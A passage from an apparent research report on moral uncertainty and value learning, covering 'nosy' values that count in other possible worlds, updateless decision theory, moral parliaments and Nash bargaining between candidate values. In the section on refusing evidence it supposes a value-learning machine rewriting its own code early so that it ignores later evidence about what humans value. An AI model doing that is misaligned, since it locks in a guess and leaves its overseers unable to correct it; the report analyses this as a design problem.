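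But some of the propositions that are true in rainbow-world are about puppy-world. One example is the proposition that the machine would have made rainbows even if humans had valued puppies. A utility function can give weight to this too:

score of rainbow-world = 100 × r + k × 100 × r′

Here r is 1 if the machine makes rainbows, r′ is 1 if it would have made rainbows in puppy-world, and each is 0 otherwise; k is the reach. Both r and r′ are facts about rainbow-world, so the function still scores only that world. Demski calls propositions like the one r′ represents "windows to other worlds".

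This doesn't require other possible worlds to be real, or even a fact about what would have happened in them, because a good proxy is enough. Somebody in rainbow-world might work out in detail what the machine would have done in puppy-world, or simulate it. Mathematics may be enough on its own, because if mathematical statements are true or false whether or not anyone proves them, some of them specify both worlds, or come close. Demski's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules and can form very complex patterns. A person who cares which patterns arise in it in the abstract, and not only in the games that somebody runs, already has nosy values.

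A value hypothesis has less influence over what the agent does in other worlds when the simulation of those worlds is unreliable. Suppose the rainbow hypothesis gives full weight to what a simulation of puppy-world shows, but the simulation has only an 80 percent chance of being accurate, and its errors are unrelated to the agent's policy. If the agent is equally confident in rainbows and puppies, making rainbows in puppy-world adds 0.8 × 50 = 40 to the expected score and making puppies there adds 45, so the agent makes puppies. If the agent started out 70 percent confident in rainbows, making rainbows would add 56 and making puppies 27, so it would make rainbows despite the unreliable simulation.

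A hypothesis can also have a stake in another world purely because of what the agent believes. In Demski's example, which is the counterfactual mugging with puppies in place of money, a powerful being in puppy-world simulates rainbow-world and creates or destroys puppies according to what it finds there. Even if the puppy hypothesis counts only the puppies in its own world, what the machine does in rainbow-world affects how many there are. Suppose the being adds puppies worth b if the machine would make puppies in rainbow-world. If the two worlds are equally likely, making puppies there adds 0.5 × b to the expected score and making rainbows adds 50, so an updateless agent makes puppies in rainbow-world if b is more than 100.

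This stake disappears without the being, whereas a value with reach keeps its stake even if nothing in its own world depends on the other world. The example also qualifies the earlier result that an updateless agent learns what to value if its values have zero reach, because the derivation assumed that no predictor links the worlds. The rest of this section leaves such predictors out.

### A world that has settled on torture

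A value can have reach, but that doesn't show that any reasonable value does. Diffractor gave the case from ordinary moral thought, the hope for a cosmic ray in a universe that has settled on torture. It appeared in a July 2018 discussion under *Complete Class* (2018), by Demski (posting as abramdemski), in reply to cousin_it, who had suggested that nosy preferences were simply irrational.

The hope requires reach only if the inhabitants are not mistaken about torture. If their own attitudes determine what is right in their world, they are not mistaken, because the value that condemns torture is false there. A machine that serves humans is in the same situation, because what the humans in a world value determines which hypothesis is true there.

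Philosophers have argued about a similar case. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999, first published in 1989) proposes that our values are, roughly, the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that for Lewis, valuing a thing means desiring to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we can imagine it fully. An obvious worry is that if we had been disposed to value torture, torture would have been a value. Lewis denies that his theory implies this, but concedes that it comes "too close for comfort".

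The worry depends on whose attitudes count when we judge another world. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, separates two kinds of account. On a non-rigid account, an act is wrong if the people in the world where it happens would disapprove of it. If a mutation or a change in the atmosphere made them approve of torture for fun, torture for fun would be permissible in their world, a result Vallentyne thinks is crazy. On a rigid account, one fixed set of attitudes, such as our actual ones, is the standard for every world. Torture for fun is then wrong in that world too, and the people who approve of it are depraved.

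Vallentyne compares the rigid account to the way the word "water" works. The word refers to a chemical, H₂O, which we identify as the clear stuff in our rivers. If the rivers of some other world contained a different clear liquid, it wouldn't be water. Similarly, our disapproval may pick out a property of acts, such as causing needless pain, and an act with that property is wrong in every world, however people there react to it. Vallentyne concludes that a rigid account is a form of objectivism, since attitudes only identify the property.

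Under a rigid standard, humans judge every world by the values they actually have, which gives those values the structure of a nosy hypothesis. If humans turn out to love rainbows, they will want rainbows made even in a world where humans love puppies. If they instead turn out to love puppies, they will want puppies made in both worlds.

Rigid humans of this kind differ from humans who care about other worlds but want each world to contain what is valued there. By this report's calculation, whether an updateless machine learns depends on that difference. Suppose both hypotheses give full weight to both worlds, but each judges the other world by the value that is true there. Following the evidence is then worth 100 + 90 = 190 whichever hypothesis is true. Always making rainbows is worth only 100, because rainbows count only in rainbow-world, so the machine follows the evidence. Caring about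 other worlds therefore prevents learning only if the agent also judges those worlds by a value that isn't true there.

In the comments under *Geometric UDT*, Demski makes the same distinction between wanting our values satisfied, whatever they are, and wanting the particular things we value even in universes where we value something else. Most people probably do both. Somebody who loves opera is unlikely to want it imposed on a world of people who prefer football, but may well want torture stopped in a world where people approve of it. If so, reach is low for tastes and much higher for moral prohibitions, and a single figure for k is a simplification.

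### If basic moral truths are necessary

Many philosophers hold that basic moral truths are necessary, like the truths of arithmetic. On this view, whether a particular lie is wrong may depend on the circumstances, but the principle that settles it is the same in every possible world. If a moral theory of this kind is true, it applies to every possible world, which looks like a strong reason to give each theory a stake in all of them.

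The necessity of moral truths is a weaker reason for this view than it looks. If torture is necessarily wrong, it is wrong even in a possible world whose inhabitants approve of it. A theory on which torture is wrong is therefore true in that world, and it applies to what they do without needing any reach. Necessity gives a true theory authority over every possible world, including worlds full of people who reject it, even if the theory has zero reach.

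If a theory is necessarily true, there is no possible world where it is false, and so no such world for it to have a stake in. An agent can still be unsure about the theory, just as a mathematician can be unsure about an unproved conjecture. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether the suffering of hens matters. The two possibilities it considers contain the same farms and the same hens, and differ only in whether a moral principle holds. If the suffering does matter, it matters on every farm there could be. The theory could then have a further stake only in what the agent would have done if, impossibly, the suffering did not matter.

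In a version of the mugging with the same feature, Omega uses a digit of pi that the agent hasn't yet computed instead of a coin. The prize would then lie in a world where arithmetic is different, and some people who would pay after a coin toss hesitate here. An agent that gives weight to such impossible cases can let a refuted moral theory keep its stake, but it needs a reason for doing so beyond the necessity of moral truth. The case for reach is stronger where ordinary facts select the right value, as they do for the machine, because nobody doubts that humans could have valued something else.

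### Desires that do not depend on being kept

People also face the question within a single life, when they stop wanting something. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks whether a person has any reason to fulfil past desires. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want this only if I will still feel like swimming then. If I no longer feel like it, I lose nothing by not swimming.

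Other desires are not conditional on our continuing to have them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who describes her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that the desire will fade. He wants her to succeed even after he has stopped caring about it. In another example, a person spends fifty years working to save Venice and paying into a fund for its preservation. At any point in those years, they would say that they want Venice saved even if they later stop caring.

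The swimmer's desire resembles a value with zero reach, and the wish to save Venice resembles one with high reach. Parfit also suggests why many desires are conditional. We often want something because getting it would satisfy us or missing it would distress us, and neither will happen once the desire has gone. Similarly, if rainbows matter because people enjoy looking at them, a universe of rainbows is worth nothing in puppy-world, where nobody enjoys them, and the rainbow hypothesis has no reach. For it to have reach, rainbows have to matter whether or not anyone there wants them, as Venice matters to its defender.

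Parfit's examples show that such desires are common and intelligible. But they support reach less than they first appear to, because of what Parfit says about changes of mind. A person can lose interest in Venice without deciding that it matters any less. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit wanted to be a poet, and he later lost the desire without concluding that poetry was less worthwhile. Other desires rest on a judgement about what is worth wanting, and Parfit finds it plausible that a person who abandons the judgement can rationally ignore the desire, except in the minority of cases where the change is a corruption.

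Responding to evidence against a value hypothesis is much closer to changing a judgement than to losing interest, because the machine learns that rainbows were never what humans valued. The Venice fund reflects fifty years of somebody's real devotion, whereas a refuted hypothesis was just a guess. So an agent might accept that many desires outlast their holders and still give nothing to a refuted hypothesis.

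Smith's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), from the same symposium as Lewis's paper, raises a related difficulty about a person who cares about justice but comes to think that reason doesn't require anyone to. The concern for justice then starts to look like a preference for one city over another. People who love Leningrad may dislike Berliners, but they can't claim that a Berliner who prefers Berlin is mistaken. One suggestion is that justice is still special because the person also dislikes the version of themselves in another possible world who doesn't care about justice. Smith finds this unsatisfying because that other self, who cares only about itself, dislikes this one in return, and each attitude looks peculiar next to the other.

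Two fully nosy hypotheses stand in this relation. If rainbows are right, there ought to be rainbows in puppy-world, and if puppies are right, there ought to be puppies in rainbow-world. Smith thinks it more plausible that a person's attitude to the other self depends on a belief that caring about justice is justified. For value hypotheses, this would mean that evidence against a value should remove its claim on other worlds as well as its claim to be true.

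One possible reply is that concern for puppy-world is justified if rainbows are the right value, but the agent learns that they are not. Updateful and updateless agents differ on whether the agent should then stop giving weight to what would have followed if rainbows were the right value.

### Refusing the evidence and paying Omega

Suppose two fully nosy hypotheses are equally likely. Under the prior, always making rainbows scores 100 and following the evidence scores 95. Now suppose the machine observes that humans value puppies. Switching to puppies in this world would gain 90 according to the hypothesis it knows to be true and lose 100 according to the one it knows to be false. An updateful machine ignores the loss and switches, but an updateless machine weights both by the prior, which gives a gain of 45 and a loss of 50, so it keeps making rainbows.

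This has the same form as the mugging. An agent that refuses Omega keeps $100 in the world it is in and gives up $10,000 in a world it knows didn't come about. Anyone who thinks the agent should pay has to explain why the machine may abandon a policy that was also the best by its prior.

An updateful machine would also have a reason to rewrite itself before it sees any evidence. In its first second, before it has observed any humans, it can predict that it will follow the evidence, which is worth 95 by its current probabilities. Rewriting its code to make rainbows whatever it sees would be worth 100. So if human values are nosy, a builder can't ensure that a machine learns just by giving it an updateful rule, unless the machine can't change that rule or learns too quickly for a rewrite to be worthwhile.

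The comparison with Omega is imperfect. Money is valuable whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the agent's payment and its possible winnings can be measured on one scale. The machine's loss and gain belong to different values, and comparing them requires an exchange rate. If a universe of puppies were worth 110 instead of 90, the same reasoning would lead the machine to make puppies everywhere. A person could therefore pay Omega but decline to make rainbows in puppy-world, on the grounds that no common measure shows the trade is good. But this would be a doubt about comparing values, so it would count equally against using expected choiceworthiness before the evidence arrives.

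The two cases also differ in who benefits. After heads, somebody receives $10,000 and can spend it. In rainbow-world, nobody receives the rainbows that the machine would have made in puppy-world. Those rainbows count only because, if rainbows are the right value, it is better for them to exist in puppy-world. A person who doesn't care about things they will never encounter will see no benefit in this, but such a person doesn't have nosy values. For people who do, the updateless argument is hard to avoid without giving up either updatelessness or the plain use of expected value. Demski gives up the plain use of expected value in favour of guarantees for each hypothesis.

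### Power from caring more widely

So far both hypotheses have had the same reach, but we have no reason to expect this of real candidate values. Lewis describes a morality with no reach. He believed that other possible worlds are just as real as ours and that real people suffer in them. Yet in a passage that Nolan quotes, Lewis writes that for people who think of morality in terms of virtue, loyalty and affection, "the other-worldly evils should not seem even momentarily relevant to morality." Lewis calls our moral aims "egocentric", which Nolan takes to include concern for one's family, country or planet.

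A hypothesis of this kind has zero reach. If it is true, the agent's own world is the one where it is true, and it gives weight to no other. An impartial theory that counts suffering wherever it occurs gives no comparable reason to ignore other worlds. An agent torn between loyalty and impartiality may therefore have one candidate with a reach of 0 and another with a reach close to 1.

This is the mixed case from the opening section, where a fully nosy rainbow hypothesis determined what the agent did in both worlds, over a modest puppy hypothesis that cares only about the world where it is true. A value can gain power over what the agent does merely by caring about more worlds.

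One remedy, as in the opening section, is to give every value the same total weight. abramdemski had discussed this with Alex Appel and found it plausible that concern for other worlds works like probability in this respect: raising it in one place lowers it elsewhere. A value with reach k then gives its own world a weight of 1/(1 + k) and the other world a weight of k/(1 + k). At even odds, these are the contributions in puppy-world:

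| Nosy hypotheses (reach 1) | Total weight | Making rainbows adds | Making puppies adds | The agent makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbows only | Grows with reach | 50 | 45 | Rainbows |
| Rainbows only | Same for every value | 25 | 45 | Puppies |
| Both | Grows with reach | 50 | 45 | Rainbows |
| Both | Same for every value | 25 | 22.5 | Rainbows |

Equal totals protect a puppy hypothesis with no reach only until the prior probability of rainbows, p, passes about 0.64. Above that, 50p is greater than 90 × (1 − p), so a fully nosy rainbow hypothesis outweighs it in puppy-world. Without the adjustment, the threshold would be about 0.47.

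When totals are equal, nosiness also reduces a hypothesis's weight in its own world. Suppose rainbows have a prior probability of 0.4 and the puppy hypothesis is fully nosy. If the rainbow hypothesis has zero reach, it keeps rainbow-world by 40 to 27. If it is also fully nosy, only half its weight is left for its own world, and it loses both rainbow-world and puppy-world by 27 to 20, so it gets nothing.

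When both hypotheses are nosy, equal totals don't restore learning, as the last row of the table shows. One could also rescale the payoffs so that the best possible outcome is worth the same on each value. With two fully nosy hypotheses, every policy would then tie at even odds, and at any other odds the more probable value would win in both worlds. The evidence still wouldn't affect what the machine makes, except perhaps to break a tie.

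Equal totals also face a moral objection, because they treat concern as a fixed amount to be divided. On an impartial theory, a second child's suffering doesn't make the first child's suffering matter less. Cutting a theory's weight in each place because it applies to more places favours narrow theories over broad ones before there is any evidence. A defender can answer that the agent has to choose some exchange rate between values anyway, and that equal totals at least don't favour broad theories, though neither choice seems neutral.

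The problem grows with the number of hypotheses. In the 2018 discussion, Diffractor considered an updateless machine that starts with a prior over many values. Its actions in our world would depend on a weighted sum of all those values, with more weight on the ones that care more about our world. Diffractor thought building such a machine would be a bad idea because the nosy values would add "a bunch of extra junk" to our world.

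False values can together outweigh the true value even when no single rival could. Suppose there are 21 equally likely hypotheses, and conclusive evidence shows which one is true. One act scores 100 on the true value and 0 on the other 20. A compromise act scores 0 on the true value and 30 on each of the others. The prior probabilities are equal, so we can leave them out. If the false values have reach k, the compromise scores 20 × 30 × k = 600k against the first act's 100, so it wins once k is above about 0.17. A single rival whose favourite act scores 100 could at best tie with the true value, and only with a reach of 1.

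Giving every value the same total weight helps here if the true value is modest. A fully nosy value spreads its weight over 21 worlds, so the 20 rivals together contribute only 600/21, or about 29, against 100 for the true value. If the true value is also fully nosy, it contributes only 100/21, or about 5, and the compromise wins again.

### Whether such values are worth modelling

In 2018, cousin_it thought all these problems would disappear if agents could leave nosy hypotheses out, having rewritten one apparent example, the fallible adviser HAL, as ordinary doubt about which world is real. abramdemski was unsure whether nosy values are rational, and agreed that they produce behaviour nobody wants from a value learner. But he wanted to know how far this behaviour is inevitable when a designer combines value learning with updatelessness.

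By 2025, Demski was arguing against assigning nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, because human values may well be nosy. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* objected to "nice neighbors", Demski's name for values that aren't nosy, because such neighbors don't care if everyone around them is being tortured.

The charge of irrationality has more force in moral philosophy than in value learning. If a philosopher could show that no true value has reach, that would be a good reason to give nosy theories no weight. But the hypotheses of a machine that serves humans describe what people value, and people can value things for bad reasons, so leaving out an attitude because it was irrational would make the description less accurate. The designer may still decide that the machine shouldn't act on such attitudes, but that would mean correcting human values as well as learning them.

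Giving nosy hypotheses a low probability may not be enough either. Suppose an agent splits each of its two hypotheses into a nosy version, with a reach of 1, and a modest version, with a reach of 0. It gives the nosy version a share s of that hypothesis's probability. In puppy-world, making rainbows then adds p × s × 100 to the expected score, and making puppies adds (1 − p) × 90. An agent certain that its values have a reach of s would get the same sums, so doubt about whether values are nosy has the same effect as partial reach.

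At even odds, this does little harm, since the agent follows the evidence unless it is more than 90 percent sure that its values are nosy. But an agent that starts out 99 percent confident in rainbows will ignore conclusive evidence for puppies if it gives the nosy version a share of just 1 percent. Equal totals only raise the required share to about 1.8 percent. Learning later that human values are not nosy doesn't help either. The nosy rainbow hypothesis also gives weight to worlds where that is true, so an updateless agent keeps counting it there.

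## The view that candidate values should bargain: moral parliaments

An agent that adds up weighted scores can leave a candidate value entirely unsatisfied, as when the updateless machine makes rainbows everywhere and no puppies. People who disagree about what to do together often avoid this by trading. Someone who cares a great deal about one issue gives way on others to get what they want on that one. On the third view, an agent treats its candidate values as if they were people making such trades.

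### How a moral parliament decides

Bostrom proposed the moral parliament in the 2009 post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, calling it a metaphor that was probably not exactly correct. Newberry and Ord later worked it out as a procedure. Each theory gets seats in proportion to the agent's credence in it, so a theory with a credence of 0.3 gets 30 of 100 seats. The delegates then negotiate, and can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. After that, each delegate votes for one option, believing that a lottery will decide and that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. In fact, the agent takes the option with the most votes.

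The false belief is there to make the majority negotiate. To use invented figures, suppose theory T1 has 60 delegates and T2 has 40.

| Option | Score on T1 (60 delegates) | Score on T2 (40 delegates) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 8 |

If T1's delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, they could pass A on their own and would have no reason to negotiate. But they believe a lottery will decide, so they expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 if everyone votes for their favourite, while T2's delegates expect 4. Both sides prefer C to that gamble, so everyone votes for C.

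Minorities lose this protection when no compromise is good enough. If C were worth only 5 on each theory, T1's delegates would reject it, the vote would split 60 to 40, and A would win. T2's delegates would have voted believing that B had a 40 percent chance, when it had none. Newberry and Ord accept misleading the delegates because a real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost no delegate supports, and because the delegates are imaginary and can be assumed not to know the real rule.

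Their main example is Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives a probability of 0.4 to a theory on which only human welfare counts, which favours the pork pie she would enjoy most. She gives 0.3 to a theory that also counts vertebrates, which favours linguine with clams, and 0.1 to one that counts all animals, which favours lentil curry. The remaining 0.2 goes to a rule against ever eating pork, which allows either of the other dishes. She would choose the pie if she followed the most probable theory, and the clams if she picked the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50 percent. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would settle on the curry, since no delegate objects to it strongly. This is their judgement of how the talks would go, because the example has no scores to calculate from. They expect the curry to have the highest expected choiceworthiness too, so the example doesn't distinguish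 the parliament from maximising expected choiceworthiness.

### What the parliament is meant to avoid

The case for a parliament rests mostly on two problems with expected choiceworthiness described earlier, fanaticism and the need for an exchange rate between theories. Newberry and Ord give the example of a fanatical theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. In a parliament, the theory's power depends only on its number of seats, so multiplying all its scores by a thousand wouldn't gain it another delegate. Its delegates can still use their few votes on the issues that matter most under the theory. In Bostrom's example, a person who is 90 percent confident in egoism and 10 percent confident in total utilitarianism lives mostly selfishly but gives some income to research on existential risks.

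Newberry and Ord also claim that a parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose A scores 10 on T1 and 1 on T2, B scores 1 and 10, and C scores 5 on both. C can't have the highest expected choiceworthiness under any credences or exchange rate, because for any weights that add up to one, either A or B averages at least 5.5. They count this in favour of parliaments, some versions of which could choose C.

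But by this report's calculation, delegates in the procedure they recommend wouldn't choose C if they judge a gamble by its average score. At even credences, the imagined lottery between A and B is worth 5.5 to each side, more than the 5 they would get from C. At any other credences, at least one side would refuse C. If C were worth 7 on both theories, the delegates would agree on it whenever the probability of T1 was between one third and two thirds. Expected choiceworthiness also selects C in exactly that range, as long as a point on one theory counts the same as a point on the other. So in a case this simple, the parliament doesn't favor compromise any more than expected choiceworthiness does, but it doesn't need an exchange rate between the theories.

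### A formula for the bargain

The procedure doesn't say which deal the delegates will reach when several would suit them all. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and borrow an answer from economics, the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. The agent chooses the option a that maximises

Π_i (u_i(a) − d_i)^(p_i)

where Π_i means multiplying over all the theories. Here u_i(a) is the expected score of the option according to theory i, p_i is the agent's credence in that theory, and d_i is the theory's score for the disagreement point, which is what happens if the bargainers reach no deal. An option is in the running only if no theory scores it below the disagreement point. The options include lotteries.

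The product requires no exchange rate between theories, because multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten multiplies every option's product by the same amount, which doesn't change the ranking. The ranking also doesn't depend on how finely theories are divided. If an agent splits its credence in a theory between two identical copies, the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent, so each option's product stays the same.

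Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options, worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two theories, and a disagreement point of (0, 0). The bargaining solution is the middle option for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, the solution shifts gradually. At a credence of 0.8, by this report's calculation, it is a lottery with a one in three chance of the first option and a two in three chance of the middle one. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness at that credence, with both theories' values on the same scale, would select the first option outright.

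The awkward part is the disagreement point. When a union and an employer fail to agree, there is a strike, but theories in somebody's head don't really negotiate and so there is no fact about what follows if their talks break down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention three candidates:

- the "anti-utopia" point, where every theory gets the lowest score available to it;
- the "random dictator" point, where a lottery picks one theory to decide, with chances equal to the credences;
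- a point fixed from outside, such as doing nothing, or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

They don't settle on a disagreement point, and the choice can matter as much as the credences. Suppose a donor has 0.6 credence in one theory and 0.4 in another, and each theory scores a split of the budget by the share that goes to the charity it ranks highest. With either of the first two disagreement points, the first theory's charity gets 60 percent. Now suppose the money would, without a deal, go into a fund that scores 0 on the first theory and 0.5 on the second. The formula then gives the first theory's charity only 30 percent, although the donor's credences haven't changed.

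An extreme disagreement point can even bring fanaticism back. Suppose there are two acts to choose between. A theory with a credence of 0.99 favours one, and a theory with a credence of 0.01 favours the other and gains nothing from failing to agree. An inequality derived by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt implies that the improbable theory gets its way completely only if disagreement is more than 99 times as far below the probable theory's second choice as that second choice is below its first. This condition is demanding, but whether real cases meet it depends on where the disagreement point is set, and nobody knows how to set it.

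They end by tentatively rejecting the approach. Their preferred rival is expected choiceworthiness with the theories put on a common scale, for example by equalising how widely each theory's scores are spread over the options. One of their two reasons, the problem of scale, comes up below. The other is about the kind of caution that the formula recommends. Maximising the product is the same as maximising

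Σ_i p_i × log(u_i(a) − d_i)

The logarithm penalises an option that does badly on some theory, so the formula can favour dividing a budget. But the logarithm applies to each theory's *expected* score, so it doesn't penalise leaving the outcome to chance. By the formula, a donor who divides the money 60 to 40 does no better than one who gives everything to a charity chosen by tossing a coin weighted 60 to 40. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be just as happy with the coin.

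This objection removes a reason for preferring the formula, because the formula doesn't capture what people find attractive about dividing the money. It doesn't favour expected choiceworthiness, which, with the same scores, is also indifferent between the division and the coin. The later, published version of the paper gives a milder verdict, that bargaining is not obviously superior to expected choiceworthiness, but "neither is it clearly inferior" (quoted in Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, 2025).

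### Giving each theory its own share

Lloyd starts with the donor, who plans to give away most of what she earns in her lifetime. She has 60 percent credence in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of the money, and 40 percent in a theory on which it should go to fighting climate change for the sake of future generations. Many people first think she should split the money 60 to 40.

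Maximising expected choiceworthiness rarely gives the same result. If, on each theory, a dollar to the better cause is worth five times as much as a dollar to the other, and h percent of the money goes to global health, the expected score is 0.6 × (100 + 4h) + 0.4 × (500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h. This is highest when h is 100, so global health gets all the money. Because the scores are symmetrical, it would also get all the money if the credence in the theory that favours it were only 51 percent.

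Lloyd's model represents each theory as an economic agent who owns a share of the donor's resources proportional to the donor's credence in that theory. The health agent owns 60 percent of the budget and the climate agent 40 percent. They may trade or sign contracts, but here neither has anything the other wants, so each spends its own share.

Ownership also supplies the missing disagreement point, since without a deal each agent spends what it owns. Bargaining from this point can give a different result from bargaining from a lottery over who decides. Suppose the health theory is risk-averse and values its share of the budget by the square root, while the climate theory is risk-neutral. Under the random dictator version of the Nash formula, the health theory would accept a smaller certain share to avoid the chance of getting nothing, and global health would receive only about half. Lloyd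 sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should cost its favourite charity money.

Kaczmarek and colleagues combine these property rights with a version of the Nash formula, and show what contracts add. Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. The first implies that she should fund a fertility programme so that more happy people exist, and the second that she should fund contraception because creating people wrongs them. If each theory's representatives spend their half of the budget separately, the two programmes cancel out and the result scores 0 on both theories. Spending the whole budget on malaria nets would score only 3 on each theory, compared with 10 for the programme that theory recommends. But 3 is better than 0, so the representatives of both theories sign a contract to buy nets.

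The shares also limit how much influence an improbable theory can have. A theory with a probability of 0.001, like the one that outweighed its rival in the earlier example, would get a thousandth of the budget, however high the stakes were according to that theory. Someone with a 10 percent credence that morality requires giving away all spare money could give away 10 percent of it.

The model is harder to apply when a choice can't be divided. Kaczmarek and two colleagues imagine somebody who is 10 percent confident that it would be right to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. One version of the model gives each theory lottery tickets instead of money, which means a 10 percent chance of pushing him. One of the three finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The alternative, which Newberry and Ord use, is to let the theories' representatives bargain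 as if a lottery would decide, and then choose the option most likely to win it.

How much this counts for depends on how far one trusts the instinct to divide the money. Lloyd notes that people also tend to spread their savings evenly across whatever funds a provider offers, so the share they hold in bonds depends on how many of those funds are bond funds. That looks like a bias. Lloyd finds that the intuition about the donor holds up much better on reflection, but other people may not.

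### Whose world a delegate cares about

None of these models was built to answer whether a value should count in worlds where it is false, but each implies an answer. A delegate in Newberry and Ord's parliament works for its theory's aims in whatever situation the agent is in, and no rule requires it to stop if the theory is false there. The delegates are therefore nosy by default. As long as the rainbow hypothesis has seats, its delegates will press for rainbows in puppy-world as much as anywhere else.

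This does little harm if the parliament meets after the evidence has come in. The agent then allots seats by its posterior, so a refuted theory has no delegates to press its nosy preferences. It causes difficulty when the parliament meets beforehand, with seats allotted by the prior, and settles a plan for everything the agent might observe. The delegates then have to judge plans before anyone knows which observation will occur, and the result depends on what they believe.

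Lloyd points out that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt implicitly give every bargainer the agent's own beliefs, whereas in Lloyd's model each theory's representative is certain that its theory is true. For the machine's two hypotheses, this is the difference between nosy values and modest ones. Suppose the hypotheses are equally likely and the machine's reading of humans will be right 90 percent of the time. By this report's calculation, the delegates score the possible plans as follows.

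| Plan | Rainbow delegate with the machine's beliefs | Puppy delegate with the machine's beliefs | Rainbow delegate certain of rainbows | Puppy delegate certain of puppies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Follow the reading | 50 | 45 | 90 | 81 |
| Do the opposite of the reading | 50 | 45 | 10 | 9 |

A fully nosy rainbow delegate values a universe of rainbows at 100 whether or not humans value rainbows. If it shares the machine's beliefs, it expects the reading to favour rainbows half the time, so it is indifferent between following the reading and defying it.

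The rainbow delegate that is certain of its theory expects the reading to favour rainbows 90 percent of the time, so following the reading gives it nearly everything it could want. It has the same stakes as a value with zero reach, but without any indifference to other worlds, because it doesn't believe that it could be in one. (The same confidence makes a delegate optimistic about the results of moral inquiry.)

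Suppose each delegate cares only about the world where its theory is true, or is certain of living there, and that the reading is never wrong. Following the reading scores 100 for the rainbow delegate and 90 for the puppy delegate, the most each could get from any plan. They have nothing to bargain over and vote unanimously, so the number of seats and the disagreement point make no difference. Even a hypothesis with a probability of 0.01 is followed completely in the world where it is true.

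Conflict between the delegates returns as the reading becomes less reliable. At 90 percent accuracy, if the machine also made rainbows when the reading favoured puppies, the rainbow delegate would gain another 10 points and the puppy delegate would lose 81. At 60 percent accuracy, following the reading is worth only 60 points to the rainbow delegate and 54 to the puppy delegate. The rainbow delegate would now gain 40 points if the machine made rainbows on both readings, so it has much more reason to fight for that policy.

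The seats matter again here. Suppose we have the 60 percent reading, a prior probability of 0.7 for rainbows, and the anti-utopia disagreement point. Under the Nash formula, the machine makes rainbows when the reading favours rainbows. When the reading favours puppies, it makes rainbows with a probability of one quarter and puppies otherwise. Expected choiceworthiness with zero reach would have it make rainbows after either reading, since even after a puppy reading rainbows score 0.7 × 0.4 × 100 = 28 and puppies score 0.3 × 0.6 × 90 = 16.2. So bargaining makes a difference among modest values. The difference grows as the evidence gets worse, and evidence about what one ought to value is rarely very good.

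### The problem of scale

A moral parliament also needs a rule for how much to decide at a time. It could vote on tonight's dinner, on a policy about dinners, or on every choice the agent will ever face. Voting on each choice separately can go badly. Suppose three theories each hold a third of the seats, and the agent faces three separate motions.

| Motion | Score on T1 | Score on T2 | Score on T3 |
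|---|---|---|---|
| First | −5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | −5 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| All three pass | −3 | −3 | −3 |

If the parliament votes on the motions one by one, each passes by two thirds to one third, and the result is worse on every theory than rejecting all three. Delegates who consider the motions together can see this and agree to reject them all. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids this result without bargaining, at least where the theories' scores are comparable, because the first motion on its own has a negative total.

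Newberry and Ord describe a related defect of parliaments that comes from voting. With three theories of equal weight, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, so what the agent ought to do depends on which pair of options is available. They regard this defect as close to unavoidable for any rule that avoids fanaticism.

Replacing the vote with a formula doesn't help. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also has $1 million to give either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more than the killing, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters more. Letting two die and donating to reduce extinction risk scores 9 on both theories. Killing one and donating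 to homeless people scores −9 on both. The other two combinations each score 10 on one theory and −10 on the other.

If Jenny treats this as a single choice, the Nash formula tends to select the first combination, as one would hope. If she treats it as two choices, the better option under one theory is the worse option under the other each time, so the formula prescribes a fair coin toss for each choice. She then has a one-in-four chance of doing what is wrong under both theories, and her expected score is 0 on each.

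Newberry and Ord grant that settling all the agent's decisions in one bargain would solve the problem, but that the bargain would be too complicated to give any practical guidance. Forty yes-or-no choices allow about a trillion possible plans, even ignoring what the agent might learn along the way. Newberry and Ord instead recommend using common sense to choose decisions for the parliament that have real moral stakes and reasonably clear options.

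Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more principled limit, on which an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should bargain over them together. Almost nobody can decide now on a complete plan for life, so almost nobody has to bargain over one. This solves Jenny's case, but it would not help an agent who faced the three motions years apart and couldn't foresee the later ones. It also makes what an agent ought to do depend on how well it can plan, so two agents with the same credences and the same future choices might have to act differently. Lloyd would let theories' representatives sign contracts about later choices, which raises the question of how much force those contracts have once the credences have changed.

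An agent that could plan without limit would not have this excuse. Its bargain would have to cover what to do after every possible observation, including observations about which value is right. The parliament would therefore meet before any evidence was in, with seats allotted by the prior, and under those conditions nosy delegates have no reason to use evidence about which value is right.

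## Bargaining between values before the evidence: Geometric UDT

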